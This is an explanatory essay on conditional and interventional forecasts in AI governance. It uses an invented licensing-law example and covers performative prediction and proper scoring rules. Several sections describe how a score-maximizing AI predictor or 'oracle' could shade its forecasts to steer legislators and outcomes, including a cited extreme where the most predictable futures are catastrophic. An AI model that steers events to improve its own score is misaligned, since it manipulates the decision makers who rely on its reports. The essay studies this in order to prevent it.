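# Conditional and interventional questions as a substitute for unconditional forecasts of AI governance

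## Three ways to ask about the future of AI governance

An unconditional forecast is a probability that assumes no particular policy, such as "a 30% chance of a serious AI incident by 2029". Everyday predictions are usually of this kind. A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is among the futures in which a government or company in fact adopts some policy. An interventional forecast estimates how likely the outcome would be if someone set that policy from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed conditional or interventional forecasts as a substitute for unconditional ones where the people who decide an outcome also read forecasts of it. This is the case in AI governance, which covers the laws, agreements and company rules under which people build and use advanced AI. A predictor here is any source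 of probability forecasts, whether a person, a market or an AI system. A decision maker is the person or body that chooses among policies after seeing the forecasts.

### Why AI governance is a hard case

Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of rain, often affect what they predict. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast whose release changes the probability of what it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of machine-learning research, describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient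 stays at home. Sociologists knew about self-fulfilling forecasts long before machine-learning researchers studied them.

No single applicant matters much to the results of a bank that has thousands, but AI policy depends on a few decisions made by a few people. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Binding federal rules would have to come from Congress, which the Democrats retake in 2027, and Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. So a president, some leading legislators and half a dozen chief executives can settle much of American AI policy, and a forecast that persuades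 a few of them may change the result.

Some of these people do read forecasts, or at least hear them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. Its introduction includes both roles a forecast can play. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation, and a few lines later that they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer toward good futures.

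On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a Senate subcommittee his guess of about 50% that AI companies will have automated their own research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo 2026). Kokotajlo once forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In the same five minutes he called on the government to intervene, in effect asking his audience to make that outcome less likely. He suggested cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from around half to, say, 10%.

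Six weeks later, his group brought the date forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lay off its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They made this forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post urged the industry to pause. The date therefore depended on a policy assumption, though most readers would take it as unconditional.

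A report of 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, moved them most. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders could not check the figure that was changing their forecasts. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and asked for legislation. The evidence does not show that METR's estimate, or the alarm that followed, caused the delay. Amodei attributed it to a higher standard of safety and denied that any specific incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest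 AI model over safety concerns* places the two events weeks apart and does not say that one caused the other. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a forecast contributed to a decision, even when they can see that the decision makers knew of it.

Human forecasters disagree with one another, so a senator can choose among them, but a trusted AI predictor might have no competitors. LawZero, the organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works on safer AI designs, is building a system called the Scientist AI around a probability estimator. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes intended uses that include answering questions such as whether a given policy would decrease carbon emissions. If every ministry and every large AI company asked the same well-proven system about the same bill, the answer could be one of the main reasons the bill passed or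 failed. The designers recognise that an estimator that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, while one that takes it into account may acquire an incentive to use it.

### One question in three forms

Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing law for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The law would require a company to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing such a model. Call the law L, and let H stand for a serious AI incident by 2029. The law and all the numbers in this example are invented.

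The unconditional question is "How likely is a serious AI incident by 2029?", or P(H). To answer it, a predictor has to consider futures with and without the law and weigh them by how likely the law is to pass, so the answer is partly a forecast of what the legislature will do. The answer is also hard to interpret. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss caseworkers at an employment office who learn that a client has a high risk of staying out of work. One caseworker may take this to mean that the client needs help to find work, while another may conclude that help would make no difference and give the training place to someone else. Similarly, a legislator who hears "30%" can't tell from that number whether the law would reduce the risk.

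The conditional question is "How likely is a serious incident if the legislature adopts the law?" To answer it, the predictor discards every future in which the law fails and looks at how often a serious incident (H) occurs in the rest. This probability is written P(H | L), where L is the law's adoption and the bar means "given". It reflects everything that tends to accompany adoption. If legislatures mostly pass such laws after a fright, then the remaining futures are disproportionately ones in which there is a real danger.

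The interventional question is "How likely would a serious incident be if someone put the law in place from outside?", written P(H | do(L)). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do() notation to distinguish observing something from making it happen. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down doesn't change the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than P(storm).

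In ordinary English "if the law passes" can carry either meaning, and most people who say it have not chosen between them.

### The licensing example

Whether a serious incident happens depends on the law and on the background danger, D. D is how hazardous the technology turns out to be, given what the models can do and how well the companies' own safeguards hold. A small causal diagram shows how the variables relate, with each arrow meaning "influences".

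```
                    background danger (D)
                      |                |
                      v                v
forecast (F) ---> policy (L) ---> outcome (H)
     |                                 ^
     +---------------------------------+
```

The arrow from F to L is there because legislators read forecasts, and the one from L to H because the law is supposed to make incidents rarer. Danger has two arrows. It makes incidents likelier, and signs of it may also move the legislature to act, which makes D a confounder, a fact that influences both whether the policy passes and how things turn out. The long arrow along the bottom stands for any effect of the forecast that bypasses the law, as when a company reads an alarming number and tightens its own security. (A well-informed predictor would also notice signs of danger, so a fuller diagram would have an arrow from D to F.)

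Applying do(L) sets the law to "adopted" and deletes every arrow that points into L, so neither the legislature's reasons nor the forecast's influence on the legislature affects whether the law is adopted. The arrows into H remain.

Now the numbers. Danger is high or low with a probability of 50% each, and the chance of a serious incident is as follows.

| | Danger high (50%) | Danger low (50%) | Average |
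|---|---|---|---|
| With the law | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Without the law | 60% | 10% | 35% |

The last column contains the interventional forecasts. Since do(L) cuts the link between danger and adoption, danger keeps its original odds in both rows, and one simply averages across them:

P(H | do(L)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

P(H | do(no L)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

The law lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points on average, with a reduction of 20 points when danger is high and 5 when it is low. These base figures assume that the forecast affects incidents only through the law, so they leave out the long arrow along the bottom of the diagram.

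The table does not determine the unconditional forecast P(H), which could be anything from 22.5%, if the law is certain to pass, to 35%, if it is certain to fail. It also does not determine the conditional forecast P(H | L), which depends on how much more likely the legislature is to adopt the law when danger is high than when it is low. If the legislature decided by tossing a fair coin, adoption would provide no evidence about danger, so P(H | L) would equal the interventional 22.5%, and P(H) would be 28.75%. Real legislatures do not decide at random, so the conditional and interventional forecasts can differ, and how much they differ is a separate question.

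### Rewarding an honest forecast

Whichever question one asks, the predictor needs a reason to answer honestly. The usual solution is a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasts so that predictors do best by reporting the probability they actually believe, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

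Take a predictor who knows that the law is dead and believes that the chance of a serious incident is 35%. If she reports 35%, her penalty will be 0.65² = 0.4225 should the incident occur and 0.35² = 0.1225 should it not. Her expected penalty is 0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225 = 0.2275. If she shades the report down to 20% so as to sound reassuring, it becomes 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.25. That is worse, and any other departure from 35% would cost her too. For a true probability p and a report q, the expected penalty works out as

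p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the second term vanishes only when q equals p.

In the algebra, p does not depend on what the predictor reports. If the report changes p, both terms change together, and an honest report may no longer have the lowest penalty. Even a predictor that isn't trying to game the score then has to look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after accounting for the effects of publishing it.

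Questions about policies seem to offer a way around this. Each concerns a branch, an assumed future such as "law adopted" or "law not adopted". Suppose the predictor publishes 22.5% for the branch with the law and 35% for the branch without it, and the legislature passes the law because of these figures. An unconditional forecast of 35% would now be wrong, but the two branch forecasts would not be, because each already took the legislature's choice as given. Zezulka and Genin argue similarly about job training and hospital admissions. They attribute the problem to forecasts of what will actually happen and recommend predicting what would happen under each option. Related hopes motivate futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use betting markets on the branches to choose policies, and the hypothetical questions that LawZero wants to put to its estimator.

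The claim to test is that a predictor that answers questions about branches never has to forecast the effects of its own forecast, because publishing the forecast may change which branch occurs but not what happens within that branch.

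## What goes wrong with unconditional forecasts from an influential predictor

An unconditional forecast of a serious incident depends partly on how likely the licensing law is to pass. If legislators read the forecast, that likelihood depends on the number the predictor publishes, so she can't choose the number before considering its effects.

### A forecast that prevents what it predicts

Suppose the legislature responds in a very simple way: the law's chance of adoption equals the published risk of an incident. A forecast of 20% gives the law a 20% chance, and a forecast of 60% gives it a 60% chance. Suppose also that legislators have no other evidence about the danger, so adoption reveals nothing about it. The risk is 22.5% with the law and 35% without it. Once the predictor has published a forecast p, the true risk is therefore

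0.225p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 − 0.125p

A predictor who assumes that no law will pass publishes a risk of 35%. Her forecast gives the law a 35% chance of passing, which lowers the true risk to 30.6%. If she publishes 30.6% instead, the law becomes a little less likely to pass and the true risk is 31.2%. The only forecast that matches the risk it produces is the solution of p = 0.35 − 0.125p, which is about 31.1%.

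The naive forecast is off by only 4.4 percentage points because this law removes a modest part of the risk. If the law prevented every incident, a forecast of 35% would lower the true risk to 22.75%, and the consistent forecast would be about 25.9%.

Philosophers have long discussed forecasts that prevent what they predict. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, repeats a classic example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant something else, so the glut never comes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears wrong in hindsight. Anyone who grades forecasts by whether they come true may therefore mark down useful ones.

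In the licensing example, a correct forecast exists, and an honest predictor can find it if she knows how strongly legislators respond to her. Any mistake about that response carries over into the forecast.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Now suppose the question is whether the law will pass, and many legislators want to be on the winning side. The law has a 10% chance of passing if the published forecast is below 50%, and an 80% chance otherwise. A predictor would then be right if she published either 10% or 80%, and wrong if she published any other number. Even if she knew everything about the legislature, she couldn't determine from that which of the two to publish.

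Suppose a predictor's forecast affects whether a law passes, so that 10% and 80% would each be accurate if she announced it. The expected Brier penalty for an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.16 at 80%. A predictor who wants the best score therefore announces 10%, and the law probably fails.

The risk of a serious incident is 33.75% if the law has a 10% chance of adoption and 25% if it has an 80% chance. By forecasting 10%, the predictor raises that risk by 8.75 percentage points to improve her expected score by 0.07. Her choice depends only on her score, not on the law's merits or any opposition to it. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts had been 30% and 95%, the penalties would have been 0.21 and 0.0475, and she would have forecast 95%, making adoption more likely.

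The Brier score rewards predictability here, since an accurate forecast of a near-certainty gets a lower penalty than an accurate forecast of a toss-up. Rubi and Johannes give an extreme example in a post on "oracles" (AI systems that only answer questions). They point out that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable futures may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. A predictor would need far more influence than any forecaster of legislation has to bring about such a future, but the incentive is the same as in the licensing example.

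A predictor who did not care about her score would not favour 10%, but she would still have to publish a forecast. If she chooses between the two correct answers by tossing a coin, the result of the toss largely determines whether the law passes.

### When no forecast is correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. The best-known reply, that a forecast can still come true after it is published, came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections in which voters flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument with a drawing in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The horizontal axis shows the forecast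 and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the curve of outcomes runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true when published.

So a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. In the incident example, the curve is a straight line that falls from 35% to 22.5% and crosses the diagonal at 31.1%, which is the correct forecast. Continuity is not necessary, though. In the example of the legislature that follows the winning side, the probability jumps from 10% to 80%, and two forecasts are still correct.

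Now suppose the legislature responds in the opposite way, because opponents of the law organise only when it looks likely to pass. The law has an 80% chance of passing if the forecast is below 50% and a 10% chance otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. If the response were more gradual, there would be a correct forecast, as the 1954 argument implies. For example, if the law's chance fell in a straight line from 80% to 10% as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, the correct forecast would be about 49.4%. But if a newspaper rounded this to 50%, the law's chance would drop to 45%.

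Harel argues that reactions break the 1954 assumptions in many real cases. Voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, and shoppers respond to the step from $39.99 to $40 more than to the steps on either side. People also react in ways nobody could have foreseen. In one example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement leads an engineer to invent one that can. Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is always impossible when reactions are this creative. That follows for predictions that are simply true or false, but a predictor who gives probabilities can assign some probability to an unknown invention and average over the possible reactions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit in a model of an economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy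 is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Forecasters can get around some of these gaps by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a randomised predictor can always be calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, however abruptly people react. For the contrary legislature, the predictor could announce 49.9% four times out of seven and 50% three times out of seven. Over many such laws, half would pass, so the forecasts would look calibrated to anyone who treated 49.9% and 50% as the same. Yet a law has an 80% chance of passing after the first announcement and a 10% chance after the second, so each forecast is badly wrong about its own law. Perdomo also shows that a calibrated predictor can have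 the largest expected squared error of any available predictor.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

A predictor can face two correct answers, or none, even if it isn't trying to score well. It steers the outcome only if it chooses its report to get a good score and takes into account how the report changes the outcome.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning, with two definitions that separate steering from ordinary accuracy. A model is performatively stable, the counterpart of a fixed point, if no other model would have done better on the data that appear after its release. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own release produces. The second definition therefore rewards a model for making outcomes easier to predict.

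They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast that minimizes expected squared loss is 75%, after which the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin easier to predict, which reduces the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

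### Why proper scoring rules reward inaccurate reports

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask how far this problem extends to probability forecasts. In their model, a principal asks an expert (a person or an AI system) to report a probability p for an event. The expert believes that after this report the event will have probability f(p), where f describes the report's influence. Only the expert knows f. The expert chooses the report with the best expected score, taking that influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, because the principal can then rely on it after hearing it.

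The incident forecast fits this model, with f(p) = 0.35 − 0.125p. With f(p) as the true probability, the expected Brier penalty becomes

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

At the fixed point of 31.1%, the second term is zero and the penalty is 0.2143. A report of 33% has the lowest penalty of any report, 0.2139, but the true risk is then 30.9%, about two points below the forecast. Overstating the risk makes the law more likely and incidents rarer, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

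Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a change into "learning", which means doing well under current conditions, and "steering", which means changing the conditions. If the predictor moves her forecast from 31.1% to 33%, she loses about 0.0004 in accuracy and gains about 0.0008 by steering.

Such gains are nearly always available. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny for a small departure from a fixed point, while the probability of the outcome shifts in direct proportion to the departure. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a proper rule with no ties for the best report, some influence function has exactly one fixed point and still makes another report score better. This can happen even if any change in the report changes the probability by a smaller amount. They also prove that if f is drawn at random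 from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 100% is both optimal and a fixed point. The 10% forecast of the law's passage is an exception. Small changes to it don't affect the legislature, so the predictor gains nothing by making them.

How inaccurate can the optimal report be? For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 100% satisfies

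p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is the slope of the influence function, or how far the true probability moves per point of forecast. In the licensing example the slope is −0.125 and the report is 17 points below 50%, which gives an error of 2.1 points. The error can never exceed half the slope, so a slope of 0.2 allows at most 10 points. For other scoring rules, let G be the expected score of an honest report as a function of the true probability. The bound is then the steepest slope of f times the steepest slope of G, divided by the smallest curvature of G.

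For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that anyone who knows a limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable proper scoring rule. But the penalties for misreporting are then very uneven. An expert might lose millions of dollars for a misreport near 67% and a few cents for an equally large misreport near 50%, and they prove that any rule with this guarantee is uneven in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

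These rules also leave the expert with a preference among several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if published. Under any strictly proper rule, either the lowest or the highest fixed point scores best, so the AI would never prefer 60% to both of the others.

They also simulated optimal reports under the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, they used straight-line influence functions with slopes from 0 to 1, which cover self-reinforcing forecasts but not self-defeating ones like the incident forecast. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst errors were as large as the theory allows, reaching 25 percentage points at 0.5. At higher slopes the errors shrank, because almost any forecast is then nearly self-fulfilling.

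One simulation used 1,000 randomly drawn influence functions for questions with five possible outcomes, dropping 52 whose calculations took too long. The report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, with the middle half of distances between 0.042 and 0.138, and on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so 0.1 corresponds to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The errors are large enough to matter, but they come from randomly generated influence functions, and nobody has measured how strongly a real legislature responds to a forecast.

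### Training a predictor to stop steering

The optimal report goes wrong because the expert chooses the forecast and its effect together. The expert could instead treat the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast, then observe the new outcome and adjust again. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind end at or near fixed points.

The simplest method is repeated retraining. In the incident example, a predictor that starts at 35% moves to 30.6%, then to 31.2%, and settles at 31.1%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. With the contrary legislature, retraining never converges. The forecast moves from 35% to 80%, then alternates between 10% and 80%.

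Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose a version for neural networks, which learn by calculating how each small change to the network would affect its loss. A stop-gradient leaves the forecast's influence on the outcome out of that calculation, so training doesn't reward the network for steering the outcome. Prediction markets also end up near fixed points if each trader has only a small share of the total weight, since no single trader can move the outcome much. A more recent paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), shows that methods that learn from one example after another converge to stability as long as their regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of examples.

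All of this requires repetition, but nobody can rerun the years to 2029 to see how a different forecast would have turned out. A developer would need many similar questions or a good simulation of how people react to forecasts.

Such training also leaves the choice between fixed points to chance. With the legislature that follows the winning side, a predictor that starts at 35% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 60% ends at 80%. The starting point strongly affects the law's chances, even though the predictor isn't trying to pass or defeat it. Researchers have proposed letting an outside procedure choose among the fixed points, or scoring several predictors jointly to weaken the incentive to steer.

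### Training on forecasts that nobody read

One reply to the steering problem is that training can avoid creating an incentive to steer. If a developer trains a predictor only on past events, its forecasts could not have affected those events, so steering could not have improved its score. A related proposal, which Rubi and Johannes trace to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps a small random share of new forecasts secret until the outcome is known and trains the predictor only on those. The predictor then learns to answer as if nobody will read its forecast.

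Rubi and Johannes doubt that this settles how the predictor will behave once people read its forecasts. The training data contain no case in which a forecast affected the outcome, so a predictor that ignores its own influence gets the same training score as one that takes its influence into account and would steer events if it could. The two differ only after release. Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor that ignores its own influence ideal for safety, but they write that it is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to make it more likely.

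Even if the training works as intended, the predictor forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the licensing law has no chance unless legislators read an alarming forecast. The predictor will put the risk at 35%, but publishing that figure gives the law a chance and lowers the true risk to 30.6%. The published forecast is therefore wrong, even though the predictor is not optimizing to influence the outcome.

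Secrecy is also hard to maintain. People who want an answer will rephrase the question, so an officially secret forecast may reach them anyway. Other predictors may also be at work. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle of this kind about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast will stay secret but that people will read the other's, so each tries to predict a market that has reacted to the other's forecast. The two can agree only on a fixed point, although their developers trained both to ignore their own influence.

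## When fixing the policy removes the forecast's influence, and when it does not

A forecast can be kept secret so that it influences nobody, but a conditional forecast can be public because it takes the reader's response as given. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), the decision maker asks for a separate prediction for each action she might take in response. A prediction affects the outcome through that response, so fixing the response removes the effect.

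*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that Hudson co-wrote, discusses three remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts: asking about a world in which nobody reads the forecast, asking only about the past, and finding a predictor that ignores its own influence. The first remedy is conditional, but its only condition is that readers ignore the forecast, whereas Hudson's later proposal covers every response a reader might choose.

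### The condition

Suppose the predictor publishes q as the risk of a serious incident with the licensing law. The substitution works if

P(H | do(L), do(forecast = q)) is the same for every q

In words, if someone put the law in place and also set the published number, changing the number would not change the risk. In the causal diagram of the licensing example, the long arrow along the bottom, from the forecast straight to the outcome, is then missing. The risk with the law is 22.5% whether the predictor publishes 5%, 22.5% or 60%, so only 22.5% is correct. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's drawing, the curve of outcomes becomes a horizontal line, which crosses the diagonal exactly once. The predictor can find that point without knowing how legislators react to her forecast.

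*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls this property "forecast-invariance" and illustrates it with a simplified epidemic. Many Covid cases occur unless policymakers impose social distancing, which they do if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Every unconditional forecast is wrong, as with the contrary legislature. If the forecaster instead publishes a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it, policymakers choose distancing and both forecasts are correct.

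Boeken and colleagues also prove that a causal diagram guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if every path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the policy. When a path bypasses the policy, they construct a world that fits the diagram but in which a contrary reaction along that path makes any published forecast wrong. Most such paths would have milder effects, but this case can't be ruled out from the diagram alone. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

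The theorem assumes no confounder. If legislators respond both to the forecast and to signs of danger, the conditional forecast P(H | L) can depend on what the predictor publishes even without a bypass, because a law that passes after a reassuring forecast suggests that legislators saw something alarming elsewhere. The interventional forecast does not have this problem. The calculations below again assume that legislators have no evidence of their own about the danger, so the conditional and interventional forecasts are equal.

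Boeken and colleagues cite the global temperature projections of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, for various air-pollution scenarios as an example of conditional forecasting. Fixing the scenario removes most of the forecast's influence here. People who read the IPCC's reports may change their behaviour, but most of what they can do about the temperature works through emissions, which the scenario already fixes. A law on AI fixes far less, because whether an incident follows also depends on companies, regulators and foreign governments, all of which can read the forecast and respond to it.

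Zezulka and Genin are more optimistic about such forecasts, but they have smaller decisions in mind. They can think of only two ways in which publishing a forecast could change the outcome under a given option: by changing the version of the option that people carry out, or by changing how well it works. In their hospital example, doctors who hear that a patient will do well once admitted may give worse care, and a patient who overhears an alarming forecast may respond less well to treatment. They set the first possibility aside by assuming that the people who decide do not also provide the treatment. They set the second aside by assuming that the forecast stays with the decision makers, or that patients are told about it with suitable care.

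They call these assumptions usually realistic for decisions about individual patients or job seekers, which they distinguish from forecasts about whole populations, whose effects they describe as diffuse and hard to anticipate. A public forecast about an AI law belongs with the population forecasts, because its readers include both the legislators who write the law's details and the companies that have to obey it. A leak is any route by which the forecast affects the outcome without changing the policy named in the question.

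### Companies that read the forecast

Suppose companies respond to a higher forecast by taking more care. Extra precautions would lower the risk with the law from 22.5% to 12.5%, and the probability that companies take them equals the published forecast q. The risk with the law is then

0.225(1 − q) + 0.125q = 0.225 − 0.1q

If the predictor publishes 22.5%, the true risk falls to 20.25%. The only forecast that is still correct after publication is about 20.5%, the solution of q = 0.225 − 0.1q. So although the question fixes the law, the predictor again has to find a fixed point, which requires knowing how strongly companies respond to her forecast.

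The predictor also regains an incentive to steer the outcome. Suppose the law is certain to pass and she receives a Brier score. By the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues, her best report is 22.9%, after which the true risk is 20.2%. The error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in the unconditional version of the licensing example. It is larger, even though the risk responds less strongly to the forecast, because a conditional forecast for a safer branch lies further from 50%. At that distance, making an outcome slightly more predictable improves the score by more.

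Companies may even react to the forecast for the branch that does not happen. After the law passes, they can still read the published forecast of 35% for a world without it, and that figure could alarm a company's security team as much as the lower one does. The two forecasts then depend on each other, and the predictor has to solve for both together.

One remedy is to add the precautions to the question. The theorem of Boeken and colleagues allows several conditions at once if together they block every path from the forecast to the outcome. Under the law, the risk is 12.5% with extra precautions and 22.5% with ordinary ones, and neither figure depends on what the predictor publishes. But the legislature controls only the law, and which figure applies still depends on how companies react to the forecast.

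### A law with more than one version

"The law" may also be too vague. Suppose the legislature could pass a strict text, which would leave a 15% risk of a serious incident, or a lax one, which would leave a 30% risk. If s is the probability that the text is strict, given that some law passes, the risk with the law is

0.15s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 − 0.15s

With s at 50%, this is 22.5%, as before. But if the forecast affects which text passes, the answer can be anything from 15% to 30%, even though the question is conditional on the law passing.

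Suppose the law's supporters hold out for the strict text if the published risk with the law is below 20%, because the law then looks worth fighting for, and otherwise settle for the lax text. Forecasts of 15% and 30% would both be correct, because the first leads to the strict law and the second to the lax one. The legislature that follows the winning side creates the same problem, but here it arises within a single branch. If some law is certain to pass, a predictor who wants the best Brier score will publish 15% because it is further from 50%.

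Everyday choices have the same problem. Someone deciding between pizza and a hamburger for lunch might ask a predictor how she would rate each meal. "Pizza" covers many restaurants, so a predictor optimizing for accuracy could use its forecast to nudge her towards a chain where the pizza is always the same. Naming the restaurant would limit this influence, and naming the dish as well would limit it further.

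An interventional question has the same problem, because nobody can adopt a law without a text. P(H | do(L)) has no definite value until the question specifies the text or how someone would choose it.

The obvious solution is to ask about a particular text. The risk is 15% with the strict text and 30% with the lax one, and publishing these forecasts changes neither risk. But a bill with ten provisions, each of which legislators could keep or drop, has 1,024 versions. A predictor would have to forecast the risk for each, and at most one of the forecasts could be compared with what happened.

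Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a large set of actions without asking about each one. She splits the list in half and asks how things would turn out if she continued the same search within each half. She then keeps the better half and repeats, so searching 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons. The search procedure determines what she will choose from each half, so it does no harm that the question "what if I choose something from this half?" is vague. The method works only if she carries the search through and the answers are honest, which Hudson tries to ensure by making predictors compete. Legislatures rarely work like this. Hundreds of members propose amendments, and regulators may settle important details years after the vote.

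But the description does not have to be complete. A detail can stay open if it has no effect on the risk, or if the forecast has no effect on how legislators settle it. Even when neither is true, the forecast's effect on the answer is limited. In the example, the two texts differ by 15 percentage points of risk. If the forecast can change the probability of the strict text by at most 10 percentage points, it can change the answer by at most 1.5 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to specify the provisions that matter most and are still in dispute, and to leave the rest open.

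### Reactions to publication

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome whatever number it contains. Suppose a rival government learns from the publication that the legislature is seriously considering a licensing law. Expecting that country's companies to slow down, it subsidises its own developers to help them catch up. This raises the risk with the law from 22.5% to 27.5%. The rival would have done the same if the forecast had been 10% or 40%.

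A predictor who foresees the reaction can publish 27.5% and be right. But her forecast can still mislead the legislature, because five of the 27.5 percentage points come from its publication rather than from the law. To see this, the legislature would need forecasts for the law with and without publication. It might then prefer not to publish either one.

The rival's reaction could also depend on the number, and then the calculation is the same as for the companies. The reaction could even reduce the risk, for instance if other governments read that the law works and pass their own.

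Hubinger and colleagues note that a forecast may also have influence if other AI systems predict it or if it changes which questions people ask next. If a rival's AI system can work out the forecast in advance, the rival can react even if the forecast is kept secret.

They also describe an AI system that predicts a stock price will fall, which leads people to sell and makes the price fall. An investor could try to avoid this by asking for the price "if I sell", but her question does not fix what other readers of the forecast do, and the price depends on them too. Each of them is better off selling once they hear that the price will fall, even if they would all prefer it to rise. A question about one person's choice removes the forecast's influence only if no other readers' actions significantly affect the outcome.

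Forecasters can sometimes avoid reactions to their forecasts by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid in Germany and Poland in which the researchers used short horizons, over which they expected new public health measures to make little difference. Short horizons are less useful for an AI law, whose effects may take years to appear.

### Where the influence goes

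Even without any leaks, the forecast still affects whether a serious incident happens. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the risk in each branch weighted by the probability of that branch:

P(H) = P(L) × 22.5% + P(no L) × 35%

Suppose the predictor's two branch forecasts put the risk at 22.5% if the law passes and 35% if it does not, and publishing them raises the law's chance of passing from 20% to 70%. The overall risk falls from 32.5% to 26.25%, but the branch forecasts stay the same because publication changes only the probability that the law passes.

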